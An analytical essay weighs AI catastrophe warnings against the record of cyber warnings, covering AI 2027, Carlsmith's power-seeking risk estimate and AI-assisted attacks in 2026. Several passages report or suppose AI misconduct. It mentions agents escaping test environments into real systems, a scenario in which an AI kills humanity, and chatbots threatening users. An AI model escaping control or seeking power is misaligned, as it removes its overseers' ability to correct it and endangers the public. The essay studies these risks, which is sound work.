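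How many false alarms are worth tolerating depends on what each one costs. *Rock is Strong* discusses Alexander's story of a security guard at a pillow shop who hears noises and always finds that it was the wind. A building like this might get robbed once every decade or two. If the guard hears one noise a week and there is one robbery every 15 years, he will check about 780 noises for each robber he finds. At five minutes a check, that is 65 hours, or $1,300 at $20 an hour. If a robber would take less than that, the guard is right not to check. A museum guard should check every time, because a robber could take much more, but if he also calls the police every time, they may stop coming before there is a real robbery.

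## AI catastrophe warnings put to the same tests

Nobody can know in advance whether a new warning is a false alarm, but anyone can check how its author put it together. The cyber record suggests looking for five things:

- Deadline: a date by which the harm will have happened.
- Threshold: a stated amount of harm that would count.
- Path: the steps that lead from the present to the harm.
- Evidence: a reason to believe each step, including the last ones.
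- No stake: a warner who gains nothing from being believed.

Events can never prove a warning wrong unless it has a deadline and a threshold. A path and evidence give outsiders grounds to believe the warning before anything happens. The warner's stake matters mostly when outsiders have to take a claim on trust. Panetta's 2012 speech had a rough path, but evidence only for the start of that path. Gartner's $50 billion forecast had a deadline and a threshold but no evidence that anyone could check.

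### The "day after" exercises

Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported for Axios on 9 October that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately rehearsing for the political reaction to an AI catastrophe. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts people off from financial services, the internet or even power and water. It could start with AI agents that escape from a company's test environment, or with a criminal who misuses a public model. Much of the planning involves educating members of Congress. The executives think regulation has no chance of passing now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe.

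Many people in the industry told Curi that they expect a major event within six to twelve months, so by October 2027 at the latest. In August, more than 100 companies had warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

Sean Lawson, who had studied the Pearl Harbor comparison with Middleton, argues in *The Day After 2* (2026) that AI companies are repeating a script from the cybersecurity debate. In this script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only after the disaster, unless fear of the scenario makes it act sooner. Journalists then treat the worry of important people as evidence of the threat.

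Lawson traces the exercises to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. In the early 1990s the RAND Corporation turned the idea into a planning method in which participants deal with an imagined crisis, then return to the present to discuss what might have prevented it. In the scenario for a 1996 RAND study, done for the Pentagon's research agency, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States during a Middle East crisis. Thirty years later the United States is at war with Iran, and Lawson notes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

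That result is awkward for the people who wrote the scenario, but a scenario can be useful to planners even if they think it unlikely. Lawson agrees that planning is worthwhile, but he complains that such exercises also work as marketing because they tell a story the company wants Congress to hear. He also made the forecast sound more official than it was. He wrote in his summary that the event "is expected" within 6 to 12 months, but Curi attributed that timing to unnamed insiders, and OpenAI told her that it does not treat its scenarios as inevitable.

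The insiders' forecast has a deadline, but it is vague about how severe "a major event" must be. In February, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) had described a catastrophic AI cyberattack as one that could shut down hospitals, black out cities and disrupt core government systems. "A major event" could mean that or something much smaller. Criminals disrupted the Costa Rican government for weeks in 2022, before such AI tools existed, so a similar attack in 2027 would fit the forecast without showing that AI had made it possible.

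The evidence also falls short of catastrophe. Curi's example of the damage one person can do is a hacker who allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers. Nobody lost access to money, power or water. The other route has more direct evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into real systems.

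### Who gains from being believed

Several critics, including Lawson, suspect the motives behind the warnings. Joe Buccino, a retired US Army colonel writing in RealClearWorld, argues that catastrophic language gives companies an excuse to resist oversight, because if only AI developers understand AI, only they can regulate it. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a Beijing university, makes a similar point about governments. It argues that American talk of "existential risks" from the most advanced models presents American companies as both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it, while China's language about safety as a global public good challenges Western dominance. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, the technology writer Karl Bode dismissed industry statements in favour of slowing down as "fantasy fluff" because he does not believe the companies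 would ever pause.

But some of the best-known people warning of AI catastrophe sell nothing, and a few have given up jobs or risked money. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. He expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth, although OpenAI eventually let him keep them.

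The companies' warnings can also hurt their own business. Curi lists proposals in Congress to ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and require a kill switch. A business that cared only about sales would have little reason to encourage any of these. Lawson could reply that a company that expects regulation anyway gains by helping to write it. The planning Curi describes fits this explanation well.

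For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts whether catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). People in industry averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and AI safety researchers 1.57. Industry was thus the most sceptical group, whereas one might expect it to be the most alarmed if the warnings were mainly a sales pitch. But the industry group had only about 18 members, and engineers who answer a survey may not share the views of the executives who brief Congress. The roughly ten safety researchers have a stake too, since their work matters more if the danger is real. Only about one in ten of the people Field invited took part.

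Field's respondents were also less divided than the two camps in public debate. While 43% thought the risks were overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of respondents must have held both views.

A warning is weaker evidence when the person giving it has something to gain, but that doesn't make the claim false. An experiment that others can repeat keeps its value whoever paid for it. The same applies to the sceptics. Buccino runs a consulting firm and Lawson asks his readers for paid subscriptions, but these interests are no reason to ignore either of them.

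### A warning in the Chinese Communist Party's journal

In November 2026, *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026) warned in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The journal has no AI model to sell. The essay adds that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and that major risks to human survival could even appear. The journal's website republished the passage eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (Qiushi, 2026).

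*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the Chinese term can also mean a looser "intelligence burst". The essay does not call for slower development.

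Human survival is a clear threshold, but the essay gives no deadline and describes the path to disaster in one sentence. Qing Yuan names no model that showed signs of escape and no experiment that revealed them. The essay also says that in 2026 criminals used AI to automate attacks on water and electricity systems in several cities around the world, but it doesn't name the cities. Lawson and Middleton criticised American officials for often talking about cyber threats in similarly vague terms.

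The Party has interests of its own. Qing Yuan condemns unnamed countries for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, and praises a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. A danger that no country can handle alone is a good argument for such a body. The essay is decent evidence that concern about losing control has reached China's official press. It adds almost nothing to the case that the concern is justified, both because of these interests and because its author may have read the same Western research as everyone else.

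### Two forecasts of harm: GPT-2 and election deepfakes

AI warnings already have a short record. It is easier to interpret if readers separate forecasts of capability (what AI systems will be able to do) from forecasts of harm (what damage will follow).

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing English. It published only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. Newspaper headlines then described the AI as too dangerous to release. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

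Prevention does not fully explain the quiet outcome, because two computer science graduates had published their own copy of the full model in August, and a determined spammer could have used that. But OpenAI had called its decision an experiment. It had not predicted a disaster, and it was vague about how much misuse would matter. The misuse it described did occur, though later than it had warned and with better models. From 2024 OpenAI reported that propaganda groups were using its systems to write posts and comments, though few of the groups seemed to reach a real audience.

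Fears about the 2024 elections were more specific. More than 60 countries were due to vote that year, and many commentators expected deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images made with AI) to mislead voters on a large scale. In January the World Economic Forum's yearly risk survey ranked misinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Later that month, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the primary. The political consultant who ordered the call said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI.

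No one has shown that a deepfake changed the result of a national election that year. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election misinformation that fact-checkers had rated on its platforms. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes and found that half were not meant to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to imitate without AI. A small effect on votes is hard to detect, so these findings are stronger evidence against a flood of effective fakes than against any influence at all. AI had made fakes easier to produce, but the difficulty of producing them had never held propagandists back much.

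### The AI 2027 scenario

The most detailed forecast so far is AI 2027, which Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its programming and then its research. By the end of 2027 they are far more intelligent than any human. The story has two endings. In one, people slow down and keep control. In the other, an AI system decides in mid-2030 that humans are in its way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Pinker (2026) quotes this second ending at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*

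AI 2027 has two endings, and humanity goes extinct in 2030 in only one of them, so the paper did not predict extinction in that year. In the forecasts behind it, 2027 was the single most likely year for the main advances, and the median dates were somewhat later. According to Pinker, Alexander has separately put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, without giving a date.

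In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the 2025 predictions in AI 2027, a scenario they had co-written. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later corrected to about 75%. The score also depends on the method. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75% even with the February data, but they trusted that figure less because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power.

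They judged most of their descriptions of 2025 correct, including AI agents that were impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. They had predicted that the leading company would be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real gap was at most two months. They had also expected no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users unprompted. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", which they list as a possible counterexample because users had partly provoked it. Their expectation was one of the few claims about misbehaviour that could be checked, and it may have been too optimistic.

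The claims about control are much harder to check. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* objected that nobody can grade a claim that a model has safe goals until something goes badly wrong. Another asked how much the forecasts change with each new piece of data, and they have changed a good deal. The forecasters moved their dates later during 2025. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the dates and reported that the forecasters felt somewhat more confident.

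Three months later they revised their forecasts sharply. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level reached five months earlier than in their scenario. In August, even the fastest version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of reaching that level by November. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

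Progress can be behind the scenario on one measure and ahead on another. The grading covered test scores, revenue and computing power, while the update concerns how much AI speeds up research. That speedup matters more for the scenario's later events, but the figure for it rests on one estimate for one company. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these unlikely to change the main result. They also use the forecast to call for a pause, so it is part of a campaign as well as a prediction.

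### Were capability forecasts too slow?

Cyber warnings erred mainly by predicting too much. Forecasts of AI capability have often erred the other way. In 2022 a research group asked 169 people, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters" with a proven record of accurate predictions, about long-term dangers and nearer events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated how well AI would do on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters underestimated it more, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

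A well-known forecast shows how such an error can arise. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing AI would need to transform the economy, and from that, when it would do so. She predicted spending and hardware prices well, but one mistake was large enough to spoil an otherwise careful forecast. She assumed that better methods would make computing about 30% more effective each year, when the later estimate was 200%. Over five years, 30% a year gives a factor of about 4, while 200% gives a factor of 243. The 30% figure came mostly from a study of an image-recognition task on which the easy improvements had already been made.

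Other forecasts expected AI to progress faster than it did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by August 2026, and four had missed their dates. Hinton suggested in 2016 that AI would overtake radiologists within five years, and Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The website tracks "the loudest public predictions", which favours bold ones. Some of the misses were also a matter of timing. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies.

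*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness: a two year scorecard* lists three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as wrong, and the rest as still open. The wrong one was that freely available models would fall far behind.

The table gives the forecasts that events have tested, at least in part.

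| Forecast | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI test scores by 2025 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Capability | Too slow |
| Gains from better methods (Cotra, 2020) | Capability | Far too slow |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (AI Forecast Ledger) | Capability | Right |
| AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 (Musk) | Capability | Too fast |
| Measurable progress in 2025 (AI 2027) | Capability | Too fast; reality at 65–75% of the pace |
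| AI's speed-up of research by November 2026 (Lifland and colleagues, August 2026) | Capability | Too slow, if METR is right |
| Misuse of GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Harm | No strong evidence within nine months; some misuse of later models |
| Deepfakes mislead voters on a large scale in 2024 | Harm | Fakes appeared; no known effect on a national result |

Careful forecasters who built models or answered set questions tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress, while executives and celebrities speaking in public tended to overestimate it. AI 2027 falls between the two groups. The claim that experts always exaggerate is therefore not a good reason to dismiss forecasts of rapid progress.

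However, accurate predictions about AI capabilities do not imply accurate predictions about harm. In both harm cases, the AI systems did roughly what people had feared, but the damage was small or hard to find. Those who warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor were similarly right that attacks would multiply but wrong about catastrophe. Two cases are far too few to establish a base rate, and neither involved a system that could do much without a person directing it.

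### Vague and explicit warnings

Buccino mainly complains that AI warnings lack a specific path to harm. When Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, he wrote that "the world is in peril" without explaining how. Buccino is right about that letter. He makes the same complaint about three bestselling books, but one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does describe a path. It spends several chapters on the story of an AI system that escapes and kills everyone, though a reader may find the story unbelievable.

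Tom Johansmeyer, the reinsurance broker who compiled cyber losses, argues in *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 RUSI commentary, that fear of AI is following the same course as fear of cyberwar. He takes the warnings' frequent use of "could" and "may" as a sign that evidence is missing. This is a fair criticism of warnings that say only that a catastrophe could happen. But any honest forecast of an unprecedented event is conditional, and forecasters can answer the criticism by saying how likely each part is.

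In a 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, broke the danger from power-seeking AI into six steps. He estimated the probability of each step by 2070, assuming that all the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that plan, understand their situation and outperform humans at important tasks | 0.65 | 65% |
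| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 0.80 | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 0.40 | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 0.65 | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 | 5.4% |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 5.1% |

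The result is about 5%. The numbers are Carlsmith's judgements, not measurements, but a reader who disagrees can say exactly where, which isn't possible with Panetta's speech or the Qiushi essay. For example, a reader who thinks companies will find safe systems nearly as easy to build can lower the 0.40 to 0.10, which reduces the result to about 1.3%.

Carlsmith's report is also easy to update. If the forecasts for 2027 are right and the first two steps are close to certain, his probabilities for the remaining four give an overall estimate of about 10%, even without new evidence about whether the systems will be safe. Carlsmith raised his own overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Doubling it in about a year shows how uncertain the original figures were.

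Yudkowsky has long objected to this kind of calculation, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, so almost anything looks unlikely once they divide it into enough steps. Ten steps at 80% each give only 11%. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination. The hurdles were not independent, because a candidate who clears the first few has shown that he is stronger than people thought, and his odds at the later ones should rise.

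Carlsmith tried to avoid this by making each estimate depend on the earlier steps, but it is hard to properly imagine a world in which those steps have already happened. The combined probability is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates. It is about 13% if every estimate is 0.10 higher, with the last capped at 1, and 1.6% if every estimate is 0.10 lower. A list of steps also leaves out other routes to the same disaster, such as a war over AI, so its total is not the whole risk.

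The opposite mistake is just as common. A vivid story such as AI 2027 can feel more likely with every added detail, although each detail makes the exact story less likely. Splitting a claim into steps guards against this mistake. Carlsmith's calculation is best used to find out which steps people disagree about, and its "about 5%" is best treated as one point in a range that runs at least from 1% to more than 10%.

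### Gartner's forecast for 2028

In a new prediction, Gartner (2026) says that by 2028 a misconfigured AI system "will shut down" essential infrastructure in a G20 country. Gartner's analyst Wam Voster suggests that the cause may be a well-intentioned engineer, a faulty update script or a misplaced decimal point, rather than a hacker. In the press release's example, an AI model that helps balance a power grid misclassifies ordinary demand as instability and disconnects whole regions.

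That path is plausible after the CrowdStrike outage, and it does not require an attacker. But Gartner gives no probability, no method and no count of similar past failures. "By 2028" could mean the start or the end of the year, and "shut down" has no minimum duration or area. A blackout usually has several causes, so investigators could easily disagree about whether AI was to blame.

As in 2021, the release also advertises a report for paying clients and a list of conferences. Its most useful advice is to build in an override that lets operators take back control. Gartner's record is a reason to ignore the certainty of its "will", but engineers who know the grid should check the mechanism.

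### The verdict on each test

Some AI warnings share the cyber warnings' weakness of having no deadline. The 2023 statement on extinction and the Qiushi essay give no dates, while AI 2027, Gartner and Curi's insiders named dates near enough for readers to see whether they were right. Carlsmith also gives a date, 2070, but it is so distant that few of his current readers will be able to check the outcome.

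AI catastrophe warnings also partly share the problem of vague thresholds. "Extinction" is far clearer than "cyber Pearl Harbor" was, but no one would be alive to score the prediction if it came true. For smaller disasters, phrases like "a major event" leave as much room for argument as "devastating" did in the 2004 survey.

Carlsmith and AI 2027 set out the steps to catastrophe at greater length than any official who warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor. Resignation letters and open statements often leave these steps out, so the criticism that warnings don't explain how a catastrophe would happen applies to some AI warnings but not to the detailed ones.

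Both the cyber and the AI warnings lack strong evidence that the ability to do harm will lead to harm on a catastrophic scale. Panetta could show that intruders had reached control systems, and AI forecasters can show that capabilities are growing quickly, often faster than cautious people expected. The missing evidence may be harder to get for AI, because nobody can test more capable systems before they exist.

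Cyber and AI warnings have both come from people who stand to gain from being believed, including security vendors, AI companies, officials and consultants. But the people warning about AI also include some who gave up money or position to speak. Their independence makes them more credible about what they have seen themselves. They have not seen the last steps to catastrophe either, so their independence can't make up for the missing evidence about those steps.

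## Whether AI removes the limits on cyberattacks

Hackers already use AI, so outsiders can check claims about AI-assisted cyberattacks sooner than most other warnings about AI. *The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) defends the most important of these claims, that AI removes the obstacles that have so far prevented a cyber catastrophe. The paper accepts that hacking has been "universally feared" for three decades but has achieved little on its own in war. It attributes this to human limits on how fast analysts can study a target, how many operations a team can run at once, and how soon it can replace a tool that defenders have discovered. It argues that AI can lift all three. The two lead authors work for Dreadnode and Cisco, companies that would gain from more spending on AI security.

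An attacker also needs to understand physical equipment, have a motive, and cause damage that victims can't quickly undo. AI could help with some of these without changing the others.

### Mythos, Glasswing and open-weight models

In April 2026 Anthropic was giving selected companies access to Mythos, a model that finds unknown flaws in software and writes programs that exploit them. *Former national cyber director* (Walden, 2026) reports that the model produced a working exploit on the first attempt 83% of the time. Kemba Walden, a former acting US national cyber director, called Mythos a reason to invest in the weakest parts of American infrastructure. Writing an exploit is only one part of an attack, but it used to require some of the rarest experts.

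Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous for public release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it let companies such as Microsoft, Google and Nvidia use the model to find and fix flaws before attackers found them. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, and Google has one called Fairwind. All three try to use what *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* (Attar and Habib, 2026) calls the "defender's window", the period in which the best models are clearly better at hacking than the ones anyone can download. Attar and Habib, who work for the investment firm Bridgewater, think the window began to close in summer 2026, when the first open-weight models that were good at hacking came out. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back or keep it from criminals.

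The programmes have found more flaws than software companies had dealt with before. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Researchers and companies had disclosed about 100,000 flaws that year, of which attackers were known to have exploited 1,363. In October, AI helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide. Security workers called the month "Black October", according to Waldvogel's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) in The Washington Post.

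Finding many flaws is partly good news, because software becomes safer when its maker fixes them. But publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts everyone who has not installed the fix in more danger than before. Attar and Habib report that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack has fallen from a month to 11 days. They also found that attacks on flaws that had no fix had roughly doubled since the capable open-weight models appeared, though better detection could explain some of that increase.

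Eleven days may be enough for Microsoft, but it is very little time for the small local agencies that run many American water systems. Walden singles out these agencies as the least able to upgrade.

### Skill and labour

In November 2026 the head of Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the country's first five attacks with AI agents, four of which succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Three of the five targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that includes electricity and water suppliers. The attackers got into two of those three but caused no major disruption. The centre named neither the victims nor the attackers. These cases are a poor guide to how often such attacks succeed, because victims reported them voluntarily and a company that never noticed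 a failed attempt could not report it.

Attackers in the recorded cases have mostly not needed rare skills. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September, some of which temporarily took down online services. It found that AI agents exploited familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords, and that the change was in their speed, persistence and low cost. The American agency CISA reached a similar conclusion. It reported "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, local governments and infrastructure operators, but gave no count and did not distinguish attempted break-ins from successful ones.

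So far, AI has mainly given attackers more labour. One person can direct agents that try to break into thousands of systems at once, and most of the systems they get into were already poorly secured. The results from Mythos show that AI can also supply expert skill, and attackers will probably use more of it as open-weight models improve.

Tools for such attacks are hard to withdraw. On 5 December the FBI warned that hackers had been using AI agents against governments, police forces and critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. Much of the warning concerned ARTEX, an open-source program made for testing a company's own defences. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), ARTEX came out in July and disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. By late November a search had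 found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the figure measures how widely the tool has spread, not how many people use it for attacks.

The FBI calls the technology "Super Intelligence", a much stronger term than the facts in its warning justify. In the campaigns that investigators have described, people still chose the targets and supervised the AI agents.

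### Time to prepare

Breaking in now takes much less time. In October Microsoft reported that AI agents used by Storm-0940, a hacking group aligned with the Chinese state, had tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 customers. In several cases the agents gained high-level access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation. Another China-based group, Vapor Panda, targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and planted malware at nine. Italy's incident response team watched AI agents break into a large number of systems within a few hours.

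Maschmeyer says that an operation combining speed, intensity and control would count against his theory. The October campaigns were fast and reached many targets, but the groups sought access and information and did not try to do severe damage. The campaigns therefore don't refute the theory, though speed has become much easier for attackers to achieve.

Faster break-ins also save little time if the rest of the operation stays slow. The first attack on Ukraine's power grid took about nine months from the first known activity to the blackout. Suppose, for illustration, that the intruders needed one month to get in and eight to learn how the equipment worked and prepare their commands. An AI agent that got in within a day would shorten the operation from nine months to about eight. If AI also made the rest of the work ten times as fast, the operation would take less than four weeks. The speed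 of a catastrophic attack therefore depends mostly on whether AI can learn how physical equipment works.

### Knowledge of physical equipment

The best evidence comes from the attacks on American water utilities and a British power plant in summer 2026. In August, American officials warned that hackers were using an AI-written program against a device that is common in critical infrastructure and had played a key role in the water attacks. A specialist at the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin (2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*) that attackers might previously have had to buy such a device or study its manuals for a long time. The specialist had "medium confidence" that one group was behind both the American and British attacks.

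The harm was small. In some American towns the hackers changed the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. The British plant shut down for four days without affecting the national supply. It isn't clear that the hackers needed AI even for these attacks, since the main suspects, Iranian hackers, had studied such devices for years and attacked water utilities before.

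AI seems to have partly loosened this limit. A model can learn from public manuals how a widely sold controller works, and that knowledge applies wherever the controller is used. But the manuals don't show which valve a controller operates in a particular town, what happens downstream when the valve closes, or which safety device will respond. An intruder has to learn those details from the plant itself, perhaps from drawings and settings stored on its computers. An AI agent could go through such files much faster than a person, but there is no public case of one doing so and then causing serious physical damage.

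### Motive

AI doesn't give anyone a new reason to black out a country. The largest hacking loss reported in autumn 2026 was a theft of more than $6 billion in cryptocurrency. North Korean hackers took it from the exchange Binance in October, according to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?* (2026), which does not say whether they used AI. The sum is more than half the usual estimate of NotPetya's damage, but the theft stopped no production and enriched the North Korean government.

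In the podcast, the cybersecurity scholar Adam Segal also discussed reports of break-ins at the FBI, the CIA, the Treasury and the US Air Force. Some seemed to be espionage or data theft, and none so far seemed aimed at disruption. He warned that investigators were still working out who was responsible, and that Iranian hackers, if involved, would care more about disruption.

Cheap tools could still weaken restraint, even if attackers' aims stay the same. Besides putting serious attacks within reach of more groups, they may make attackers harder to identify. If dozens of groups use the same public program, investigators can rely less on the habits and custom tools that once distinguished them, and a government can't threaten to retaliate against an unidentified attacker. Nobody had publicly identified the Swiss attackers by late November.

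### Reversibility

Bahrami and colleagues propose comparing the speed of attack with the speed of repair. Their boldest claim is that if attackers can break systems faster than defenders restore them, the country as a whole suffers lasting damage, even though the damage to any single system would be temporary.

Suppose AI agents disable 100 company networks a day and technicians can restore 80. The backlog grows by 20 networks a day and reaches 600 after 30 days, even though every network can be repaired. If technicians can restore 120 a day, no backlog builds up.

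Attackers will probably slow down, however. They use up their easiest targets first, and defenders learn from each attack what to fix. Companies can also disconnect from the internet, which is expensive but stops new intrusions from outside. No known attack in 2026 kept many victims out of action by striking faster than they could recover.

Some evidence supports the other half of the argument, that defenders are slow. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI was "not quite as good" at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. His colleague Arun Sundararajan said that detection had improved dramatically without a similar improvement in correction. In November 2026, Americans felt the effects of organisations trying to speed up corrections.

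### The outages of November 2026

On Thursday 12 November, Microsoft's email service failed in 74 countries and was down for almost 24 hours (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). Microsoft's *Preliminary Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the failure to a defect in a fix that the company had begun installing in July on its gateway servers, which direct traffic to its services. Under certain loads, the defect used up a server's memory and processing power until the server stopped responding. Microsoft's tests had missed this because they mostly used weaker machines, on which the problem was milder.

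Nothing happened for more than three months. Then traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moved to the same gateway as email while nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was out of service. Servers began to fail when the American working day reached its busiest hours. Automatic systems redirected traffic from the failed servers to healthy ones, which then failed too, and within two hours more than 80% were unresponsive. Restarted servers failed again under the waiting traffic, so Microsoft had to take servers out in groups, correct the defect and bring them back slowly. Users lost no email, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), although many messages arrived late.

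The next afternoon, communications failed at 17 American air traffic centres. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded planes nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Officials said workers replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable in Arkansas had caused a flood of data, which overwhelmed an older system.

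More failures followed within days. On Monday, a problem at JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, delayed payments at several banks, and United Airlines held back departing flights. On Tuesday, failures affected Apple, the hotel company Marriott and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA). The table lists the five cases with the clearest official explanations. It draws mainly on *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) and *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (ABC News, 2026).

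| Organisation | Date | Effect | Stated cause | Link to flaws found by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 12–13 November | Email down for almost 24 hours | Defect in a July fix, with heavy traffic and reduced capacity | None stated |
| FAA | 13 November | No departures for more than four hours | Cable replacement overloaded an older system | None stated |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Delayed payments, also at other banks | "Software bug" | Reported, but not confirmed by the bank |
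| Apple | 17 November | App Store and other services down | Internal update | None stated |
| NSA | 17 November | Classified network offline | Maintenance | Director of national intelligence blamed patching after the PHP alert |

Officials did not blame an attacker. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that these were separate failures linked to maintenance and technical changes. The homeland security secretary said he was 98 percent certain there had been no cyberattack. Clayton also said that some systems, including some at the NSA, had "not come back up" after organisations patched the PHP flaws. In *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, Tangermann (2026) relays a Washington Sun report that bank executives privately told Congress something similar.

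Hurried patching of flaws that AI had found therefore became the main explanation. Yuval Itzchakov, a co-founder of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches now go into important systems within hours, often without full testing. The number of patches alone could also matter. As a rough calculation, if each patch has a one in 1,000 chance of causing an outage, a company that installs 60 in a month has about a 6% chance of at least one outage. If it installs 1,200, the chance is about 70%. No company needs every Microsoft patch, but installing more patches raises the risk at smaller numbers too.

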